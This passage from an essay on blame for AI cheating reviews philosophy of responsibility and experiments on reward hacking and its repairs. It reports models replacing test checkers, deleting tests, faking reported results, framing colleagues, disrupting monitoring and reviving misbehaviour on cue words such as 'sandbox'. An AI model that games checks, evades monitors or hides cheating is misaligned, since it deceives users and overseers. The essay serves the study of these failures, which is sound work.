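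A trained model most resembles Plum in the second case of Pereboom's argument, since its developer shapes its tendencies and then leaves it to act. But the argument, if sound, does not move blame from the model to the developer, because the developer's staff did not choose the influences that formed them either. In a deterministic world, they would have the same excuse as the model, and so would the adviser and the manager who set his quota.

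Anyone who wants to excuse the model and still blame the developer has to find a relevant difference somewhere in the series. Philosophers call this a soft-line reply. In one version, manipulation excuses because of how the act is related to the manipulator. In another, it excuses because it bypasses the victim's own capacities for judging and choosing. The bypassing version applies to Sally but not to Ernie, who had no capacities for Diana to bypass, so it does little to excuse a model whose capacities all come from training. A recent soft-line reply, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), concerns only the first case, in which the neuroscientists control Plum directly, so it doesn't cover an agent that works for hours without its developer intervening.

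McKenna takes the hard line, which denies that manipulation clearly excuses Plum. He starts with the fourth and last case, in which Plum can feel remorse, guilt and resentment, and grew up morally as other people do. An open-minded person should therefore be unsure whether he is to blame. If no step in the series makes a difference, she should be equally unsure about the first case. Harry Frankfurt went further and held that the origin of the conditions that lead a person to choose does not affect how freely he acts.

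The hard line gives less support for blaming a model than it seems to. McKenna's argument relies on Plum having the emotional and moral life of an ordinary adult, and nobody has shown that a language model has such a life. If a model lacks one, that lack clears it of blame, and its training only explains why it lacks one. If a future model had such a life, its developer's influence would not be a complete excuse.

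De Marco and Cyr also describe positions between full blame and none. McKenna has suggested that a manipulated person can be fully responsible for an act without being responsible for the character behind it. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum in the first case deserves less blame because doing the right thing is harder for him than for an ordinary person. Other philosophers suspect that people excuse the victim partly because they already blame the manipulator. That would be a form of the pie fallacy, and a reason not to treat a developer's guilt as proof of a model's innocence.

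### Whether a model can deserve blame at all

Recent work is divided on whether AI systems have the capacities that blame requires. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some do, in a limited sense. Their example is Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he finds a man lying in the road and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody will find out what he did. His conduct shows that he lacks good will, even though he does not hate the man, and that is enough for people to call him ruthless and disapprove of him.

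Altehenger and colleagues think that an AI system's conduct can also show a lack of good will. On this view, a coding model that deletes tests might deserve disapproval for its indifference to whether the program works, even if it has no wish to harm the user. They argue that such blame is useful even when its target cannot take part in a conversation, because it registers a protest, shows commitment to a norm and can start a discussion among other people. But they distinguish blame from punishment and from any duty to explain oneself, and they do not claim that a model deserves punishment or owes an explanation.

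*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) accepts that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, but holds that the model is not a proper subject of responsibility. Responsibility, in its view, stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) compares human conversation to scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. It argues that people assess a model's outputs but the model does not track commitments itself, so it cannot have the standing of a participant.

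The two sides agree that a cheating program is a bad piece of work and that a person or company must answer for it. They differ on whether the criticism applies to the model or only to what it produced. One reason to apply it to the model is that o3 looked for answers across many runs, a habit that could not belong to any single output. But a machine with worn brakes has habits too, so a habit does not establish that the model has a will, good or bad.

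If a model did resemble a person, the charge against its developer would also be more serious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer, OpenMind, that erases the thoughts of an AI called Emma whenever they conflict with its goals for her. The paper calls this "wrongful brainwashing". If a model can have the kind of mind that deserves blame, training it may itself wrong it, in a way that setting a quota does not wrong a worker.

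### Many copies of one worker

Developers run many copies of a model at once, all with the same parameters, which changes what a control chart can show. Suppose 20 copies of a coding model each attempt 100 similar tasks, and the model has a 5% chance of cheating on each task. The copies will average five cheats each, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.18, and an upper control limit of about 11.5. One copy may cheat nine times and another once, but as with the bead workers, the difference is due only to chance. Replacing the copy that cheated nine times achieves nothing, because the new copy has the same 5% chance of cheating on each task.

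If one copy of a model cheats 30 times, the cause is specific to that copy. In a factory, the manager would check both the operator and the machine. But the copy has the same skills and character as the others, so the cause must lie in its tasks, its instructions or something it read while working. Copies that read one another's messages can also influence each other, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, so a jump in cheating across hundreds of copies may start with one message.

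Apart from such events, a model's recurring failures come from common causes by construction. Deming held management responsible for common causes because it controlled the conditions of work. But his workers had habits and consciences that no manager had given them, which is partly why some ambulance staff left slow response times alone while others "corrected" them. The owner of the shoe factory bought the bad thread but did not make the sewing-machine operators, whereas an AI developer chooses the grader and the tasks and also makes the model that does the work.

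If anyone deserves blame for recurring cheating, this puts most of it on the developer. The developer cannot defend itself by saying that the grader was sound and the model had a bad character, because it produced that character too. Whether the developer was negligent still depends on what it could have foreseen and what it did about the risk.

Blaming the developer does not settle what it should repair. Every copy of the model shares the same grader and the same ingrained habits, so a flaw in either could produce the same chart. The shoe factory's tests could identify the thread as the cause because someone could change the thread and keep the same operators. A developer wholly to blame for a careless reward might still need to retrain the existing model first, and one to blame for releasing a model with a known habit might find that changing the reward is the cheapest lasting repair.

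### Whether there may be nobody to blame

If the model cannot deserve blame, and the developer could not have predicted what it would do, there may be nobody left to blame. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives based on them. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, which gives her control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down her house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

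Matthias argued that machines that learn break this arrangement. In one of his examples, an elevator system adapts to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system changed its own settings after installation and that nobody could have predicted this delay. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so Matthias thought that its errors were unavoidable and not merely product flaws. He did not believe that society would give up such machines, so he concluded that it faced a responsibility gap.

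His examples fit today's language models imperfectly. The elevator kept learning after the sale, while a developer usually stops updating a language model's parameters before release and can test the version customers will use. But his point about neural networks still applies. Nobody can tell everything a model has learned by inspecting its parameters, so tests can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions.

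One reply to Matthias is that the person who starts the machine keeps enough control to deserve blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this reply to Robert Sparrow's case of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. The paper argues that the commander had enough control because the weapon could have been left switched off. But Matthias also required knowledge, and a commander who had every reason to trust the weapon did not knowingly take a serious risk.

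The better reply is that people can be responsible for a kind of harm they had reason to expect, even if they could not predict the particular case. Matthias conceded in a footnote that his elevator maker, which could not predict one particular delay, might still be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. Wells Fargo's leaders could not predict which banker would open a false account, but Raphaelson knew that high goals increase the percentage of people who cheat. A developer can know that training with a weak grader will probably lead to an exploit without knowing which one. The responsibility gap then covers only kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. The designers of the flipped block might once have had that excuse, but OpenAI did not, because its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April 2025 update.

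Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, also denies that there is a gap in culpability but finds gaps in other forms of responsibility, including accountability (roughly, the duty to explain what happened and why) and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm beforehand). These are easier to lose among several parties. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which discusses lonely people who turn to chatbots for advice, describes "mutual deflection", in which each party points to the system's complexity to reduce its own share of responsibility. Thompson's problem of many hands would lead us to expect this, and his answer, to examine each person's part separately, still works.

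Blaming the people behind a model works less well if nobody can find them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that autonomous agents may act in the economy without a human operator. It recommends finding ways to hold the agent itself accountable, or an associated party such as its owner. This practical proposal concerns who pays and who can be made to stop, so a society could adopt it without deciding that the agent deserves blame.

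### The user as a second incentive designer

In everyday use, someone other than the developer sets the target. A user who tells an agent to get the tests passing by tonight is also setting an incentive, and may know less about the agent than a sales manager knows about his staff. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask of machines when they delegate tasks to them.

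In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while claiming a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. In the second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were similar in both studies, counting only those who delegated in the program conditions.

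| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people obtain false reports without specifying any. Köbis and colleagues think this made cheating morally easier, because people could avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The comparison was slightly biased against the dial, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. Because the program just adjusted the rolls until they reached the total the dial called for, the experiment is evidence about the people who set goals, not about how often a language model games them.

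The vagueness of the instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine received them. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from people. In a later study, in which a tax on earnings went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare 83% of their income on average and people to declare 85%.

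Who received the instructions made the larger difference. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they were paid to comply. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models are now old, and others may behave differently. Three of the four still complied with most of the die-roll requests after a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. An explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of the user's message, was the most effective remedy.

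A human worker who refuses a bad instruction protects the customer, and protects the manager from its results. Someone who gives the same instruction to a compliant model loses that protection, and so has more reason to be careful. The user who sets the dial to profit has little excuse, because false reports are the only way to earn more. A user who asks an agent to make tests pass deserves little blame the first time it deletes one, because it could have made an honest repair instead. She deserves more if she has caught the agent deleting tests before and gives it the same instruction again.

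## Experiments on repairing the objective or the model

Wells Fargo made several repairs at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each one helped. AI researchers can test repairs separately by training the same model many times and changing one thing each time. Since 2025, several groups have done this with models that cheat. Some repaired the training objective, and others tried to change what the model learned from a flawed one. Several repairs that looked complete failed in unfamiliar situations.

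### Closing the loophole

The simplest repair is to remove the exploit. *Steering RL Training*, an online post, describes a test of this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers trained it on programming problems and rewarded it when its code passed a checking function called run_tests. But the model could write its own run_tests, which replaced the real one and could approve any code. The instructions named the function but didn't mention this loophole.

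Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. During training it found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of the test problems. On another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the checker. When the researchers repeated the training with the loophole closed, the model cheated about 0% of the time. Only the loophole differed, so this is strong evidence that the model learned to cheat from its training environment.

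The researchers knew where the loophole was because they had put it there, but developers often don't know where a loophole is. The post therefore also tests repairs that leave the loophole open and rely on a monitor to flag cheating during training. In one version, flagged answers lost their reward. In the other, called screening, the researchers left flagged answers out of the training update.

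With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both models also ended up better at programming than the one trained without a loophole. That surprised the researchers, as did the 0.9%. Screening removed every successful cheat, but it kept answers that both solved the problem and replaced the checker, so the habit of replacing the checker kept growing.

Real monitors make mistakes. When the researchers reversed 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts, one penalty run went wrong because cheating still earned more on average than an honest wrong answer. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned 3 more. The 3-point penalty left a caught cheat with 0.5, while an uncaught one earned 3.5. With 90% of cheats caught, cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. The break-even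 calculation predicts this for problems the model can rarely solve. With a 6-point penalty, a caught cheat would have earned −2.5 and the average would have fallen to −1.9.

A poor monitor also penalises honest work. When the researchers used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, it was right only about half the time during training. It still gave some protection, because it flagged about 85% to 95% of the cheats, but the model it supervised learned much less about programming. With equally accurate monitors, screening reduced programming skill by about 2.3 points less than penalties did, but it let more cheating through. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

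The post measures only this kind of cheating, on problems like those in training. It does not test whether a model that learns to replace a checker also learns to behave badly elsewhere.

### Whether cheating spreads to other conduct

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its models developed it after learning to cheat in the company's training environments. The UK government's AI Security Institute could not inspect those models or the details of their training, so it wanted to know whether the result held elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment for the Institute with open models.

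Researchers trained two models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family on programming problems with three loopholes. One loophole let a program quit early and still pass. In the first version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most training runs. The reward conflicted with the instructions, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

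The researchers then gave the models six tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. One tested whether the model would frame a colleague, and another whether it would disrupt monitoring. A second AI model judged the answers and counted them as misaligned only if they showed clear bad intent, such as deliberate harm, rather than confusion.

In the runs with the worst scores, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague 18% of the time and the larger one 27%. The smaller GPT-OSS model did so only 4% of the time, but disrupted monitoring 18% of the time. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with the loopholes closed. Most of the models that could cheat misbehaved more on these two tests than the models that couldn't, but the larger GPT-OSS model hardly differed. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used a single setting of a penalty that keeps a model close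 to its starting point for all the models without loopholes, but several settings for the others.

In the second version, the instructions did not mention the loopholes. Instead, the researchers had already trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers trained each Olmo model twice, from different random starting points.

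| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average over all six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller Olmo, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Smaller Olmo, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Larger Olmo, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Larger Olmo, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The 65% on the framing test is alarming, but it accounts for most of that run's average. The other five tests averaged about 2.4%, so the misbehaviour in this run was narrower than the term "emergent misalignment" suggests. The gap between 65% and 39% also shows how much chance affects the result, since both runs used the same model and method.

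A developer who repaired the environment would get models like those trained with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was clearly better behaved after such training. The benefit for the smaller one was less certain, because it drifted slightly towards misalignment even when it had no loopholes to exploit. Closing a loophole can't remove misbehaviour that comes from another part of training. In the larger model of each family, the invented documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found.

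A misconfiguration produced a third version, which combined the documents with the instructions. In this version, one run of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague 71% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than its comparison models. The researchers concluded that they had reproduced the cheating consistently but the emergent misalignment only inconsistently. They also hand-picked a saved copy of each model from soon after its cheating peaked, so the scores don't describe a typical point in training.

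This evidence makes it worthwhile for developers to close loopholes even when the cheating itself seems harmless, because some models that learn to cheat also become worse in other ways. It doesn't show that cheating in training reliably has this effect.

### Correct answers that taught cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes a case in which a model did not turn out honest even though its grader never rewarded a cheat. Someone who blames the objective might not expect this result.

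Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special treatment, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then had it attempt each problem ten times, kept only the honest answers, and checked them by hand. Finally, they trained the model on these answers, but replaced the instruction that encouraged cheating with a more innocent one.

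On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the baseline, and nearly as much as a model trained normally on only cheating answers. A comparison model, trained on honest answers without the changed instructions, cheated less than before.

The likely explanation is the reasoning before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Each answer ended honestly, but in many of them the model considered the tests in a way that the innocent instructions had not asked for. Suppose a company trains new support workers on notes from colleagues who solved every ticket, and many of the notes mention how easy it would be to close the ticket unsolved. The recruits would learn to think about the shortcut even though they saw only good outcomes.

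A reader of the post suggested another mechanism. Some problems are hard to cheat on, so a model that talks about cheating on them and then answers honestly is already being as dishonest as the problem allows. Keeping only honest answers would favour such problems. Azarbal replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest answer even where cheating was common. This weakens the reader's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

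The experiment shows that a developer can check every result correctly and still teach a model a bad habit. It doesn't prove that a model can go wrong under a perfect objective. The check on the final answers was perfect, but the training also reinforced the reasoning, which nobody had checked for thoughts of cheating. The objective was therefore still flawed if it includes everything the training reinforced.

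The researchers said their method was "almost certainly not" the reason that today's leading models cheat, since it relies on an unusual swap of instructions. They confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. But it appeared in every OpenAI model they tried, so it probably did not come only from a quirk that GPT-4o-mini passed on to itself.

### Asking for the cheating during training

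Azarbal and colleagues turned honest answers into harmful training data by pairing them with more innocent instructions than the ones that had produced them. Conversely, a model may learn somewhat less from examples of cheating if the training instructions ask for it, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program that gave the right answer for a single test and failed otherwise. Ordinary training on these examples taught the model, Qwen 2 7B, to cheat. The researchers then added to every training problem a sentence asking for code that worked only on the given test. When they tested the model without that sentence, it cheated less and solved more problems correctly than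 after ordinary training. With two of the four sentences they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though none of the examples was an honest solution. It had probably learned correct programming syntax and how to follow instructions without learning to cheat by default.

They obtained similar results in three other settings: flattery of users in maths problems, abusive replies on Reddit, and restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern. Every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, so the model learned to score by that word. Telling the model about the pattern during training prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

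The same paper offers a rough mathematical account of why this works. Training changes a model only as far as the examples differ from what it already does. If the added instruction makes the model cheat before training begins, there is little left for training to teach. The predicted change in cheating under ordinary instructions is

*k* × (rate of cheating in the examples − rate the instruction already produces),

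where *k* is the share of the change that carries over from the training instructions to ordinary ones. Suppose a model normally cheats 5% of the time, the examples cheat 90% of the time, and *k* is 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) A weak instruction that makes the untrained model cheat 30% of the time leaves a gap of 60 points, of which 48 carry over, so the model ends up cheating 53% of the time. A strong one that produces 80% leaves a gap of 10 points, and the model ends up at 13%. In a small test of the theory, *k* was usually close to 1.

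The theory predicts that instructions which produce more of the bad behaviour before training will protect better. In four of the five cases tested, the correlation between bad behaviour beforehand and protection was between 0.57 and 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The prediction failed in the fifth case because the model had not learned to follow instructions, so none of them made it cheat. A developer can use the prediction to compare instructions cheaply before paying for any training, but it is rough. For the maths problems, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

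The instruction can also block a trait the developer wants. In one test, the examples were both empathetic and playful, and the researchers tried to prevent only the playfulness. Because playful replies tend to be empathetic too, the model learned little of either.

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed examples or grader unchanged. Wichers and colleagues describe it as changing the instructions to match the oversight, whereas developers usually change the oversight to match the task. In a support team, the equivalent would be a manager who can't change the pay rule and so tells everybody to close tickets whether or not they are solved. A worker who does so is following a bad order and isn't deceiving the manager. The method alters the task, but its purpose is to protect the model's disposition, so it is best described as a repair to what the model learns from a bad objective.

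Its success is evidence that what a model becomes depends on how its instructions present cheating, as well as on whether cheating is rewarded.

But the evidence for inoculation prompting is weaker under reinforcement learning, which Wichers and colleagues did not test. In *Steering RL Training*, some models trained with inoculation prompts cheated little afterwards, while others learned to cheat almost completely, and the most protective prompt also reduced programming skill the most. When Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on the smaller Olmo model, the models asked to cheat were among the worst offenders in framing colleagues and disrupting monitoring. They describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's.

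The method also requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked, which could help a malicious user.

### When the misbehaviour comes back

A model that behaves well without the training instruction may behave badly when given a similar instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment* for three types of repair: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

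The researchers first trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programs with security flaws that the user had not asked for. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer like code, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code, so diluting the bad examples had mostly hidden the problem.

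Training on good examples afterwards did better. It is the only one of these experiments that repairs a model already spoiled by its training, as a developer who discovers a bad habit late would need to do. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions resembled code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which was a large improvement, though the original model gave no misaligned answers.

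To test inoculation prompting, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. The training instruction asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful replies to everything else. When they included this instruction again during testing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's false answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. These misaligned answers went against the instruction, which asked for wrong answers only to trivia.

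Prompts other than the original instruction can also trigger the behavior. In a harsher test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. After training, most of the resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler unless they were given that instruction, when they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% in models that had not been inoculated. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A second inoculation instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona. These results don't establish how often a given instruction will fail, but they show that an apparently harmless sentence can bring the persona back.

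Including reasoning in the training examples seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.1, another model trained on false trivia answers, gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the original instruction. That fell to 3.1% when the examples included reasoning, which typically explained that the user had asked for wrong answers. Training a model on its own answers also helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own attempts, so results there may be better, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test it.

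O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) later tried to draw a firmer boundary by teaching the model about it in advance. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, they invented a word and taught it to the model in a stage between general learning from text and training as an assistant. Their documents described AI systems that misbehaved for research purposes in a mode named by that word and behaved well everywhere else. They then trained the model to give dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice while telling it that it was in that mode. Since nobody normally uses the invented word, ordinary instructions should not have triggered the bad behaviour.

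The boundary held in part. A 120-billion-parameter model gave dangerous advice at a rate of 49% without the method and 21% with it. But other words for the special mode raised the rate again, although the invented word itself never appeared in the instructions.

| How the instructions described the AI assistant | Dangerous advice | Misalignment on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special mode | 0.21 | 0.17 |
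| In "sandbox" mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| In "simulation" mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| In "quarantine" mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The same words had no such effect before the training on dangerous advice, when every version had a rate of 0.00 for dangerous advice and 0.02 on the other tests. The model had therefore learned to treat the words as cues. "Quarantine" raised the rate of dangerous advice slightly above the untreated model's 0.49, though the 0.49 was measured without the cue. Words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" also appear in real work, particularly when developers test a model. A model with a cue of this kind could do more harm if it wrongly believed it was in a simulation, a mistake Claude models made in Anthropic's tests.

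The method was also hard to reproduce. It did not work reliably on a model a quarter of the size, and on a much larger one it reduced the broader misalignment but hardly changed the dangerous advice. Giving the 120-billion-parameter model six times as many documents made it worse, with a rate of 0.38 compared with 0.26 in that set of runs. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on dangerous advice and about as well on the other tests, with much less work.

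The results were better with reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded the model directly for dangerous advice, the version taught with the widest range of documents stayed well behaved outside the special mode in every run, while ordinary inoculation failed in at least one run. But when they also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions, the formatting became a cue for misbehaviour.

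A clean result on the standard questions can therefore mean either that the model is sound or that the questions happen to avoid the cue. Developers can add matching cues to the tests if they know what was in the training examples, but otherwise they are unlikely to guess them.

### Rewarding admission

If neither the training reward nor the tests reliably reveal cheating, a developer might ask the model whether it cheated. Reading its reasoning won't always be enough, because in some of the Institute's training runs, a model worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheated in its answer.

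OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early, proof-of-concept way of training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article, reports that Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. After its main answer, the model produces a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes several of the researchers, who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" and say the model can report itself and still keep the reward it earned by misbehaving.

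The task reward and the confession reward must be kept separate. Suppose a cheat earns 1 point on the task and a truthful confession adds 0.5. A model that cheats and admits it earns 1.5, while one that cheats and denies it earns 1, so training favours admission. If the model lost its task reward by admitting the cheat, it would earn only 0.5, and training would teach denial unless the developer caught most of the lies.

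The same reasoning lies behind just culture in hospitals, where penalties can lead staff to hide what they have done. Staff hide it out of fear, which a model may not have, but the two incentives have the same effect on what gets reported.

The comparison fails because OpenAI's scheme lets the confessor keep the reward. A hospital may spare a nurse who reports her own mistake, but it doesn't normally pay her a bonus for it. OpenAI's scheme is more like letting a Sears adviser keep his commission on the unneeded springs if he tells head office about them. That would be outrageous as a judgement of what he deserves, especially to the customer, but it might be an excellent way to find out how many springs were unneeded. A just culture would not protect him, because it excludes deliberate harm, so OpenAI's scheme is more lenient than the workplace version. That leniency is acceptable if the model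 has no claim to be treated as it deserves.

A confession doesn't stop the cheating. In the example, a model that fails honestly and says so earns 0.5, a full point less than one that cheats and confesses. Confessions help afterwards, when the developer uses them to find faulty tests or decide which models to retrain. If the developer used them to reduce the reward for the same attempts, the incentive to lie would return.

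The method also depends on someone being able to tell true confessions from false ones, and on the model recognising what it has done. On some of METR's tasks, o3 described its exploit as what the user wanted. A model that believed this could report it honestly, and the developer would still not learn of the exploit. The OpenAI researchers present their central claim, that this training will produce maximally honest confessions, as a hypothesis.

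### What each repair costs and assumes

The costs below are rough judgements, except where an experiment measured a loss of skill.

| Repair | Cost | What it leaves unrepaired | What it assumes about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the loophole | Low once the developer has found it; the search may be expensive | Models already trained, and loopholes nobody has found | The environment taught the model to cheat |
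| Penalise or screen out detected cheating | A monitor for every attempt, and lost skill if it often errs | Cheating that the monitor misses | The model cheats because cheating pays |
| Check every final answer correctly | High, except where a reliable check exists | Reasoning that leads towards cheating | Training rewarded the wrong results |
| Inoculation prompting | One extra instruction, and sometimes lost skill | The flawed reward, and misbehaviour that a cue can revive | The model learns a general habit because nobody asked for the cheating |
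| Teach a special mode in advance | A large set of documents and an extra stage of training | The same as inoculation prompting | What the model already believes shapes what it learns |
| Train on good examples afterwards | Thousands of examples | Some misbehaviour tied to cues | Better examples can overwrite the habit |
| Reward confessions | A second reward and a reliable judge of honesty | The cheating itself | The model recognises its cheating but has no reason to report it |

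A repair can succeed even if it rests on a wrong or incomplete assumption about the cause. Penalties stopped Qwen3-4B from cheating while the loophole stayed open, so a successful penalty doesn't show that the environment was sound. Inoculation protected models trained only on examples of cheating, so its success doesn't clear whoever chose the examples of blame. The pair of Qwen3-4B runs that differed only in the loophole comes closest to testing the cause, but it identifies the source of just one habit in one small model. A developer facing an unexplained habit in a large model would need to repeat that comparison for each suspected cause, with another round of training each time.
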